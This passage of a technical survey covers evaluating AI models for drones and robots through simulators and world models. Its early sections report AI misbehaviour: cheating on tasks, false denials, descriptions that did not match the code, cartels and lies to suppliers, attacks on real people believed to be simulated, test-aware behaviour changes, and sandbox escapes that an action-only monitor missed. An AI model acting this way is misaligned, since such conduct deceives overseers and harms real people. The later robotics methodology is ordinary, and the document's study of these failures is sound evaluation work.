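The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. This matters for robot tests where a model keeps notes and code from practice episodes, or where several models share a log. Vaid's results suggest deleting a cheat from such records instead of just marking it as wrong, and starting scored runs with a fresh model and clean notes.

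These cheating rates come from computer tasks, not from drone or robot tests, so they don't show how often a model would cheat while flying. The related evidence for robots is Claude Fable 5.1's false denials about entering a private office. Those denials weren't attempts to raise a score, but they are a good reason to score a flight from the simulator's records instead of the model's account.

A quick reading of the transcripts may not be enough either. When peralice first looked at the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 sounded honest and the grader seemed wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code.

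### When the model recognises the simulation

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may change how the model behaves. Evaluators want evaluation invariance, which cheema (2026) defines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* as consistent behaviour whether or not the model believes it is in a test.

Andon Labs has seen this problem in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Petersson (2026) describes in *Vending-Bench* how Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a customer's refund because the customers were only part of the simulation. Models also formed price cartels and lied to suppliers without being asked to. Scoring only the final balance doesn't reveal such behaviour and can reward it. But if a model thinks the customer isn't real, its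 behaviour is uncertain evidence of how it would treat a real one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the runs of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

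A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for stronger evidence of a link between suspicion and behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how large the changes in behaviour were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

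Models that know they are being tested may behave better or worse. peralice added one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, awareness of the simulation gave Fable 5 a reason to behave worse. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that a model's real behaviour will be worse than its measured behaviour.

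Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

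This evidence about awareness all comes from tests of software agents, including a simulated business and cybersecurity work, rather than from drone or robot tests. Awareness probably matters less for tests of skill, since a model that knows a sign is simulated still has to find and read it. It could matter more for tests of collisions, privacy and flying close to people, where a model might take risks it considers harmless in a simulator.

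### Testing for awareness and reducing it

The DroneCATS prompt describes the model as "an autonomous drone pilot in a simulator". The team used the same prompt for the real flights, so the models flew real drones after being told they were in a simulator. An evaluator could easily test the effect of this wording by flying the same simulated episodes with and without the words "in a simulator" and comparing collisions as well as successes. If the results match, the words make little difference, though the model may still recognize the simulator from its images.

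Reading the model's reasoning is a weaker check than it used to be. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was six minutes. A model that can do this might also recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

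Watching only the model's actions has limits too. AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% applies to a pre-release version without its safeguards and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. For a drone, it makes sense to monitor both the reasoning and the actions, and to compare them with the simulator's records.

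More realistic scenes may make a simulation harder to recognize, but they cost more, and a better model may still notice the difference. Andon Labs has also put models in charge of a real shop, café and radio stations. A model dealing with real customers has no excuse to act as if nobody can be harmed, but real conditions never repeat exactly. When GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro at the café, the publicity from the café's opening had already passed, so the two models' profits weren't comparable.

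As a compromise, Petersson describes copying a real situation into a simulation and replaying it. Andon Labs ran 25 trials with each of four models, giving them the history of a radio station up to a listener's request for a Nazi-era marching song. Grok 4.3 played it in over 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. An evaluator could similarly replay a real flight up to the moment a person walks into the drone's path and let each model choose what to do. The recording can supply everything up to that choice, but once a model turns the drone in a new direction, a simulator has to generate the camera's next images.

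## How well simulator scores predict real robots

Simulator scores can support three kinds of claim about real robots. The first gives a success rate, for example that a drone will reach its target in about 64% of flights. The second ranks models, for example that one will fly better than another, which can be true even if both scores are much too high. The third and weakest gives the direction of a change, for example that a new version flies better than the old one.

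The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and its performance on the same task with real hardware. If simulation adds 20 points to one system's score and takes 20 from another's, the ranking can be wrong as well as the success rates.

### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests N systems both ways. Sᵢ is the simulated success rate of system i, Rᵢ is its real success rate, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and 1 means a perfect fit:

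r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²)

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the systems, and zero is best:

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0
MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Mean bias shows whether the simulator is too generous or too harsh on average:

Mean bias = (1/N) Σ(Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The paper points out that Pearson's r penalizes a simulator that ranks every system correctly if its scores don't follow a straight line against the real ones, and that noise can change r a lot when the systems perform alike. MMRV weights each ranking mistake by the difference in real success rates, so reversing two policies that succeed 50% and 52% of the time adds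 little to the score. But if all the real success rates lie within 5 points of each other, MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator reverses the whole order.

DroneCATS provides a small example because it tested five of its models both in simulation and on a real drone. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Simulation | Real flight | Difference (points) | Largest rank violation (points) |
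|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.4% | 45% | +19.4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.2% | 30% | +16.2 | 25 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 31.2% | 55% | −23.8 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 10% | +11.2 | 0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The simulator overestimated the two frontier models' scores by 16 to 19 points and underestimated the fine-tuned model's score by 24. These errors mostly cancel out in the mean bias, so its value of +4.6 points makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. The mean absolute error is 14 points. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is (10 + 25 + 25 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 12 points, or 0.12, and the correlation (r) between simulated and real scores is 0.73.

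The simulator therefore predicted success rates poorly but ranking better, with eight of the ten pairs in the right order. It also correctly predicted that fine-tuning Cosmos3-Edge-2B, the one change between versions, would help in real flight.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.91 for still targets but 0.14 for moving ones. On the real drone, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat its simulated score when the target stayed still but never succeeded when it moved. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports a rank correlation of 0.57 across all 20 combinations of model and task type, and concludes that the benchmark can stand in for real flights before anyone flies. Its figures support that conclusion only for still targets.

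Each model made only 20 real flights, so most of the individual differences in the table could be due to chance. The real flights also had a smaller target radius and half the time limit, so part of the gap may come from these changes rather than from the simulator.

### How robots learned to slide along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a simulator by whether models that score better in it also score better on a real robot, not by how realistic it looks. They measured this with the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores, which they named the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC).

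One test used a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given point in a room with cardboard obstacles. Researchers scanned the room to make a simulated copy, then ran nine navigation policies in both. Each policy drove five routes in each of three room layouts, three times per route, for a total of 405 real runs and 40.5 hours of driving. The simulated runs took less than a minute.

With the simulator settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their results in the real room varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls it hit instead of stopping, a convenience that many simulators and video games share. Each policy had trained in simulation for 500 million steps, and some had learned to cut corners by sliding. Because the software measured each slide as a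 straight line, some of the recorded routes passed through walls. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something, so these policies failed badly.

Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with and without sliding and with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The most predictive setting had no sliding and no noise. It raised the SRCC from 0.18 to 0.844 for success, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short routes. On the second score, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

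The simulator setting that best predicted real results had no motor noise, which is odd because real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model, based on measurements of this type of robot, didn't match the conditions in the room. A realistic-sounding detail can make a simulator less predictive if the detail is wrong.

The improved figures are probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same real runs they used to calculate the correlation. Even without that problem, a correlation of 0.844 from nine policies has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97. Turning off sliding was still clearly right, because it removed a shortcut the real robot can't take. An evaluator who only wanted the best policy would have chosen correctly with sliding on or off, although with it on, that policy led by only 0.01 on the route score.

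### SIMPLER and matched scenes

SIMPLER, the simulator from Li and colleagues, tests robot-arm policies trained on real demonstrations. It places simulated objects and a simulated arm in front of a photograph of the real background, rather than recreating the whole scene. Li and colleagues also copied the surfaces of real objects onto the simulated ones and recoloured the simulated arm to match the real one.

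The researchers matched the simulated arm's movements to the real arm's by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the hand's path agreed with the real one. When they had only copied the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm picked up.

The comparison covers six policies on three types of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The table gives averages over these tasks.

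| Method of predicting real results | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER with matched appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| SIMPLER with randomized appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Prediction error on recorded demonstrations | 0.308 | 0.375 |

The last row shows an offline test, which measures how closely a policy's predicted movements match those in a recording. It did not reliably predict which policy would work on the robot, so closed-loop testing justified the extra effort in this case.

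The strongest evidence for SIMPLER is a prediction that Li and colleagues made before testing it on the real robot. In simulation, the success rate of the policy Octo-Base rose from 0% to 29.3% when they recoloured the arm to look more like the real one, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When they then wrapped the real arm in various gift papers, performance again dropped more for Octo-Base.

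SIMPLER also predicted how much some scene changes would lower success. For two policies, new patterned table surfaces lowered success by 24% on average in simulation and 25% in reality, while new plain colours lowered it by 2% in simulation and 4% in reality. The simulator was therefore useful for finding what would disturb a policy, even though its success rates were sometimes far from the real ones.

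### The same simulator with other robots and policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested SIMPLER and tested two other simulators, using five newer vision-language-action models (VLAs), nine tabletop tasks and a different robot arm. The study changed one thing at a time: the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot handled. It included 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, or about 45 real attempts for each policy and type of change.

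| Simulator | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| REALM, after briefly fine-tuning the policies | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's correlation with real-robot results was 0.924 in the original study and 0.402 in this one. The new study used different policies, tasks and hardware, so it doesn't contradict the old result. It shows that a published correlation applies to one combination of simulator, robot, tasks and policies, and an evaluator who changes any of them has to measure it again. The averages also combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the lighting and image quality changed.

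The study also tested whether policies failed for the same reasons in each simulator as in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts. Only REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most, so a developer relying on it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

The last row of the table shows results for policies that were trained on a few demonstrations in the simulator before being tested there. A policy trained only on real images may fail in simulation because simulated images look different, and this extra training reduces that problem. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, simulator scores were a worse guide to which changes hurt a policy than they were with no simulator training, probably because the policies had memorized the simulated tasks.

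Simulators built from videos show the same dependence on the combination. Ranawaka and colleagues report that SimFoundry, which turns a video into a simulated scene, had an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 for five types of policy on seven tasks. In the same comparison, the correlation for an older system, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower, at about 0.3. But *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a modified version of PolaRiS to build its scenes and found a correlation of 0.89 and an MMRV of 0.06.

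H2RBench's different purpose may explain part of the difference. It compares four methods for teaching robots from videos of people. For every method and task, Xiao and colleagues trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and another with real ones, then tested the first in simulation and the second on a real robot. Their correlation therefore shows whether a training method that works in simulation also works in reality, not how a particular policy would perform after moving from one to the other.

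*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates for four policies. Each policy was tested in familiar and unfamiliar scenes with familiar and unfamiliar objects, with 100 simulated and 20 real trials of each combination on each task. The simulated and real rates were also nearly equal, which is rarer than a high correlation and supports claims about the success rate itself. This is encouraging because one task was folding cloth, which is hard to simulate.

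*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller real-world check. It covered three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. The same two policies succeeded in simulation and in reality, and the third failed in both. If success and failure were equally likely, all three results would match by chance one time in eight.

Jangir and colleagues also collected 8,749 human judgements of which simulated robot had done better, and the resulting ranking of six policies was the same as an automated grader's. But both the people and the grader were judging simulated robots, so their agreement isn't evidence about real ones. More usefully, they found that all the policies scored much higher on SIMPLER's four scenes than on 70 scenes made from the same collection of real videos. Four scenes can easily be unrepresentative, even if each one matches reality well.

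### Where the gap comes from

Appearance matters most when a policy has learned from a narrow set of images, as the gift-wrapped arm showed. Fixing only part of the appearance can make simulator scores worse at predicting real results. In SIMPLER's drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.142 with the background and drawer matched but not the arm, and 0.050 with all three matched. Li and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent appearance confused the policies.

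Errors in the simulated motors and joints also reduce agreement with real-robot results. With the best joint settings, SIMPLER's MMRV for picking up a can was 0.031. Two less accurate settings raised it to 0.070 and 0.100.

Contact and friction matter more for some tasks than for others. Changing the weight of the can or the friction of the gripper and drawer altered success rates in SIMPLER by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. A gripper can lift a can even if its grip is slightly off. Stacking and insertion tolerate less error, and Xiao and colleagues had to adjust the friction of some objects and of the gripper's fingertips. Jangir and colleagues say that fine contact, such as putting a charger into a socket, is still hard to simulate.

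Simulated sensors are often more accurate than real ones. In the study by Kadian and colleagues, the simulated robot always received its exact position. The real robot's own sensors gave a position that was off by about 40 cm on average, twice the distance that counted as reaching the goal. The researchers replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to 7 cm. This made the comparison fair, but it narrowed the gap by improving the robot, so anyone who deploys the same robot without the scanner should expect worse results.

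Delay widened the gap between simulated and real performance for the slower drone models in DroneCATS. Delay is a particularly harmful source of error because it affects some models much more than others, which can change their ranking.

The least tested question is how well simulators predict a robot's performance around people. SIMPLER's tasks involve a robot arm and a few objects, with nobody reaching across the table or moving things. Simulated people can also behave very differently from real ones. Zheng and colleagues found that their simulated users replied to an assistant far more often than real people did.

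### Why published correlations are so high

Many of these studies report correlations around 0.9, but they usually compare only four to nine policies. With five policies, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.99. Removing a single model can also change the result substantially. In DroneCATS, the correlation is 0.73 with all five models, 0.99 without the fine-tuned one, and 0.46 without the untrained version of Cosmos3-Edge-2B, which never succeeded in simulation or the real world.

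That last figure also shows the effect of including very weak systems. Suppose real scores equal simulated scores plus a random error. If s is the standard deviation of the simulated scores and e is that of the error, then the correlation is about

r = s / √(s² + e²)

The same simulator error of 10 points gives a correlation (r) of 0.95 for systems whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.45 for systems with a standard deviation of 5. SIMPLER's six policies included three versions of RT-1 saved at different stages of training, one of them from near the start. Telling that version apart from the finished one is easy, so the published correlation is a poor guide to how well the simulator would help an evaluator with the harder problem of choosing between two good policies.

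Some studies also combine tasks of very different difficulty, which can inflate the correlation. H2RBench's correlation comes from 16 points, one for each method on each task. Pick-and-place is easy for all four methods and insertion is hard for all of them, and differences between tasks account for about 73% of the variance in the simulated success rates. If the real rates vary in the same way, simulated scores that reflected only each task's difficulty, and no differences between methods, would still reach a correlation of about 0.85. WorldComposer's 16 points similarly combine familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each task, but that leaves fewer points.

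Many simulators closely match the scenes in which researchers test the real robots. This is sensible when an evaluator cares about one kitchen or warehouse, but it gives little evidence of how well a general benchmark predicts real performance. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared both kinds of simulation with the same real results. Scores on CortexBench, a general collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with the real scores, so higher simulated scores tended to go with lower real ones. In simulations designed to match the real set-ups, the correlation was 0.895.

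*MolmoSpaces* (2026) avoids part of this problem by taking its real results from other projects. Its simulated scores for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real tasks in RoboArena, where people run and judge robot policies in many places. Results for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials. An evaluator can do something similar by adjusting the simulator with one set of policies and tasks, then calculating the correlation on another.

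### What carries over to general-purpose models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from policies trained to control robots. The statistical problems apply equally to general-purpose models, since a correlation from five language models is as uncertain as one from five VLAs. The findings about joints and motors probably apply too when a standard controller carries out the model's commands. If several models use the same controller, an error in it is more likely to shift all their scores in the same direction.

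The sensitivity to colours and surfaces may not carry over to general-purpose models. They have learned from a much wider range of images than Octo-Base, so an unfamiliar arm might confuse them less, but none of these studies tested that. Evaluators often can't fine-tune these models in the simulator, because many of the strongest are available only through a company's servers. They could give the models practice episodes instead, but no one has yet measured whether that makes the scores more predictive.

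General-purpose models are less likely than trained policies to exploit simulator flaws such as robots being able to slide along walls, unless the models train a policy or repeatedly revise a program in the simulator. However, they may recognize that they are in a simulation and behave differently, which is a source of error that trained policies don't have.

The larger difference is response speed. Small trained policies usually respond quickly, and most of the robot-arm tasks in these studies involve objects that stay still. High correlations under those conditions are weak evidence that simulator scores would predict real performance for a model that takes three seconds to reply while its target moves away.

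There are still few direct comparisons of simulated and real-world performance for general-purpose models. Besides the single-drone flights, DroneCATS compared three commanders on the addition task. In simulation, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 80% of episodes and Qwen3.5-9B in 10%. These scores correctly identified the weakest commander but did not predict the gap between the other two on real drones, where Gemini succeeded in five of six flights and Opus in three of six. With so few flights, that gap could be due to chance, and the commanders also lacked the map they had in simulation.

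Lu and colleagues ran a navigation system that uses a general vision-language model in a real building and in a simulated copy. The system's real and simulated paths differed by less than 0.3 metres on average. Because the study tested only one system, it can't show whether the simulator would rank several systems correctly, but it suggests that scanned rooms can be realistic enough for such a model to choose similar routes.

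For now, evaluators can reasonably use a well-matched simulator to drop clearly weaker models and to check whether a large change helped, at least when the target stays still. To choose between two strong models, or to say how often one will succeed on a real drone, they need real flights of the same task.

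## Using video-prediction models as simulators

The simulators described so far are programs built from 3D models and physical laws. An evaluator can instead use a world model, a network trained on video to predict what a camera would see after a given action. The policy then acts inside a video that the network generates during the test. This avoids most of the work of rebuilding a real scene, but the generated video may not obey the laws of physics.

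### How the test runs

Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, tested policies for a surgical robot this way. They adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video-prediction model, to recordings of the robot and ran each test as a loop:

1. The policy receives a real image from the robot's camera.
2. It proposes a series of movements, and the software passes the first 12 to the world model.
3. The world model generates the next 12 frames, which cover 1.2 seconds.
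4. The last of these frames goes back to the policy, which proposes new movements.
5. When the video reaches its maximum length, a person or a trained classifier decides whether the policy completed the task.

In the notation used earlier, the world model W replaces both the transition function and the sensors:

ôₜ₊₁, …, ôₜ₊₁₂ = W(ôₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊₁₁)

Here ô is a generated image, except at the start, where it is real. A video of 750 frames takes 63 rounds.

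A hand-built simulator stores the position of a surgical needle, so software can check whether the gripper is holding it. A world model stores no such state, so success has to be judged from the video it generates. *WorldGym*, for example, uses a vision-language model to judge success.

### Compared with a hand-built simulator

| | Hand-built simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 3D models and physical properties for every object | Recordings of the robot and its commands, plus training |
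| Visual match | Often needs long adjustment | Starts from a real image |
| Physical guarantees | Objects persist and follow programmed laws, with simplifications | None |
| Range of scenes | Whatever someone has modelled | Any starting image, but less reliable far from the training data |
| Scoring | Software can read the true state | A person or a model judges the video |

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that making a conventional simulator look like the real scene can take experts months. A small world model can take much less work. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), one person spent about six hours per task recording a robot handling objects, and training took about 18 hours on one graphics processor. Larger world models need far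 more data. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) used over 12,000 hours.

World models are most attractive for materials that are hard to simulate. Conventional surgical simulators need each tissue's physical properties to be specified explicitly, and Zbinden and colleagues say that even advanced ones don't model complex tissue realistically. A world model instead learns from recordings how tissue moves.

### Agreement with real robots

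Wang and colleagues compared four types of policy, at several stages of training, in their world model and on a real two-armed robot. The four tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping small pieces into a tray. Each policy started from the same 20 positions in both settings. The two sets of scores were strongly and positively correlated on every task, and the world model's scores were slightly too high on all but the pushing task. The conditions were favourable, because the starting positions came from the same distribution as the world model's training data.

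The surgical study tested three policies, both half trained and fully trained, on four suturing tasks. Each policy made ten real attempts per task. Across the 24 combinations of policy, training stage and task, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.718 when people judged the videos and 0.756 when a classifier did. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Training data and judge | r | MMRV | Mean bias (points) |
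|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures, judged by people | 0.71 | 0.129 | +14.0 |
| Successes and failures, judged by classifier | 0.67 | 0.096 | +15.3 |
| No failures, judged by people | 0.62 | 0.146 | +32.5 |

When people judged the videos, the average correlation within single tasks was almost as high as the overall correlation, so differences in task difficulty did little to inflate the overall figure. Correlations for individual tasks ranged from 0.47 for handing over the needle to 0.84 for tying a knot.

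The classifier agreed with the human judges at 0.836 (where 1 is perfect agreement), and the two humans agreed with each other at 0.811, so the classifier can replace human judges with little loss of accuracy. However, that agreement doesn't show that the generated videos were correct. In a smaller test on pig tissue, one policy succeeded in eight of nine generated attempts and seven of nine real ones, but nine attempts of each kind are too few to show much.

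The Gemini Robotics Team adapted Google's Veo video model and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the eight-second episodes. The adapted model ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team also edited the starting images to change the background, add toys as distractions or introduce an unfamiliar object, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance most. In the videos, the robot often reached for a familiar object instead, which may explain why. Predicted and real success under these changes correlated at 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06, but with only four kinds of change, a correlation that high could still be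 due to chance.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the closest agreement with real-world results. They ran eight policies, starting from the first images of real trials in RoboArena, and generated 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard. Even with only eight policies, the 95% interval is about 0.94 to 0.998. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors, or about three hours for each hour of video.

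In that comparison, GPT-4o gave each video 0 to 5 points, with partial credit when the policy had made progress before the world model broke down. With plain success rates instead of these scores, the correlation was 0.901 (interval about 0.54 to 0.98). RoboWorld is therefore strong evidence that a world model can rank policies, but weaker evidence that it can predict how often they succeed.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as spacecraft and mine tunnels. Scores from the edited scenes still correlated at 0.970 with the original leaderboard, so the ranking hardly changed. Nobody ran the robots in a real mine, so we don't know whether the ranking is correct there.

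### A harder test of individual tasks and failures

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models and found much weaker agreement. Most of their tests used a conventional simulator as the reference instead of a real robot, so they could rerun the simulator to see how much results vary by chance. On 20 two-armed tasks with five policies, success rates from two runs of the simulator correlated at 0.942. The best world model correlated with the simulator at 0.597, and the other six ranged from −0.307 to 0.260.

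Different methods of averaging may explain part of the contrast with RoboWorld. Jeon and colleagues averaged about 520 videos per policy over many tasks, which can cancel out errors on individual tasks. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task first. A world model could therefore rank policies well overall but poorly on any one task.

World models can also misrepresent why a policy fails. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference episodes and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing instead of grasping. In a further 400 real trials with a humanoid robot, the world model that best reproduced failures in sweeping trash was not the best at reproducing failures in collecting clothes.

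Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of small scene changes, using 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which success rates in the reference simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. The world models understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Because the researchers selected pairs with large differences, a world model that always predicted no change would also count as understating them.

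Evaluators can use generated video to find real dangers without first putting anyone at risk. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into scenes and found that, in the generated video, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. Another robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both behaviours recurred when the team tried them with real props. But a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a robot is safe, because the world model may miss the small change that causes an accident.

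### How generated video goes wrong

Errors grow over long episodes because each generated frame becomes input for the next. The network usually predicts from real frames during training, but in a test it predicts from its own slightly wrong ones. If a cup drifts a centimetre to the left in the generated video, the policy reaches for the new position, and the network then predicts the next frames from a movement that would never have happened in the real scene.

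Developers can reduce this drift by training the network on imperfect input. Wang and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier frames, and their world model then runs stably for over ten minutes. Stable video can still be inaccurate, and their comparisons with real recordings covered only 19.2 seconds. Jeon and colleagues train on both the network's own predictions and recorded frames. Using only predictions would weaken the connection between actions and results, because the next recorded frame doesn't follow from a predicted one.

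Objects can also appear or vanish. In one Veo video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. In RoboWorld, an object could disappear after the policy had correctly picked it up, and a plain success score would count this as the policy's failure. RoboWorld therefore had GPT-4o judge progress from two fixed cameras and use the wrist camera, where such errors were most common, only to detect breakdowns. Using the wrist camera to judge success as well lowered the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.970 to 0.862.

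Video-prediction models often make contact between objects too forgiving. Zbinden and colleagues saw a needle snap into a misaligned gripper. They also saw a needle fall out of a perfect grasp, but errors in the policy's favour were more common. An automatic judge can miss such faults. *RoboGaze* (2026) describes one that gave a video 4 out of 5 for physical consistency even though a hand passed through a cup. The surgical classifier has a separate label for impossible events and counts an attempt as a failure if one occurs before the task is complete.

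A world model's predictions are harder to check for actions outside its training data. Zbinden and colleagues fed their model handmade movements unlike any in its training data but didn't run them on the real robot, so the resulting videos can't show whether the predictions are right. The same problem can arise in ordinary tests, because a poor policy may make movements that no skilled operator would.

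### Why training on successes inflates scores

Suppose in every training video, a gripper that reaches a cup closes around it and lifts it. A network that always predicts a rising cup fits these videos as well as one that predicts a rising cup only if the gripper has closed. If a policy leaves the gripper open, the first network still shows the cup rising.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this for a simplified case. Let x be the situation, a the action and f(x, a) the predicted chance of success. If the data contain only one action a = π(x) for each situation, then the predictor

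h(x) = f(x, π(x))

ignores the action it is given but has exactly the same training error as f. The data therefore give the network no reason to learn what other actions would do. The proof shows that a network can ignore the action, not that it will.

Experiments show that leaving failures out of a world model's training data can make it overestimate success. In the surgical study, doing so raised the average overestimate from 14.0 to 32.5 points. Xu and colleagues altered successful movements of a real robot arm, for example by releasing a cup too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then gave 30 failing sequences to a world model fine-tuned only on successes, and it predicted something closer to success for 27 of them. After training that included verified failures, it did so for 10.

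Those counts come from an automatic comparison with images of real successes and failures, which was more likely than human judges to class a video as a success. When an earlier version of the world model generated videos for 15 of the failing sequences, the automatic method classed 13 as successes and human judges classed 8 as successes. After the model was trained on failures, the automatic count fell to 6 and the human count to 0.

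An evaluator has to check for false failures as well as false successes, because a world model can reduce false successes by predicting failure for everything. On one set of simulated tasks, the retrained model rated only 2.5% of failing sequences as likely successes, but it rated 99.4% of successful ones as likely failures.

Overestimates may be largest for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success with results from a conventional simulator in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline predictions followed the line

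predicted = 0.919 × actual + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would score 91.4%. This narrows the gap between good and bad policies. Training on altered actions and their results reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

Some world models instead underestimate how often a policy succeeds. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, and the team lists contact with small objects as a weakness. In one simulated task, DreamDojo showed three policies failing to grasp a soup can in 98% to 100% of episodes, when they actually failed at that stage in 18% to 36%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a score from generated video is an upper limit on a policy's actual success rate.

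### General-purpose language models

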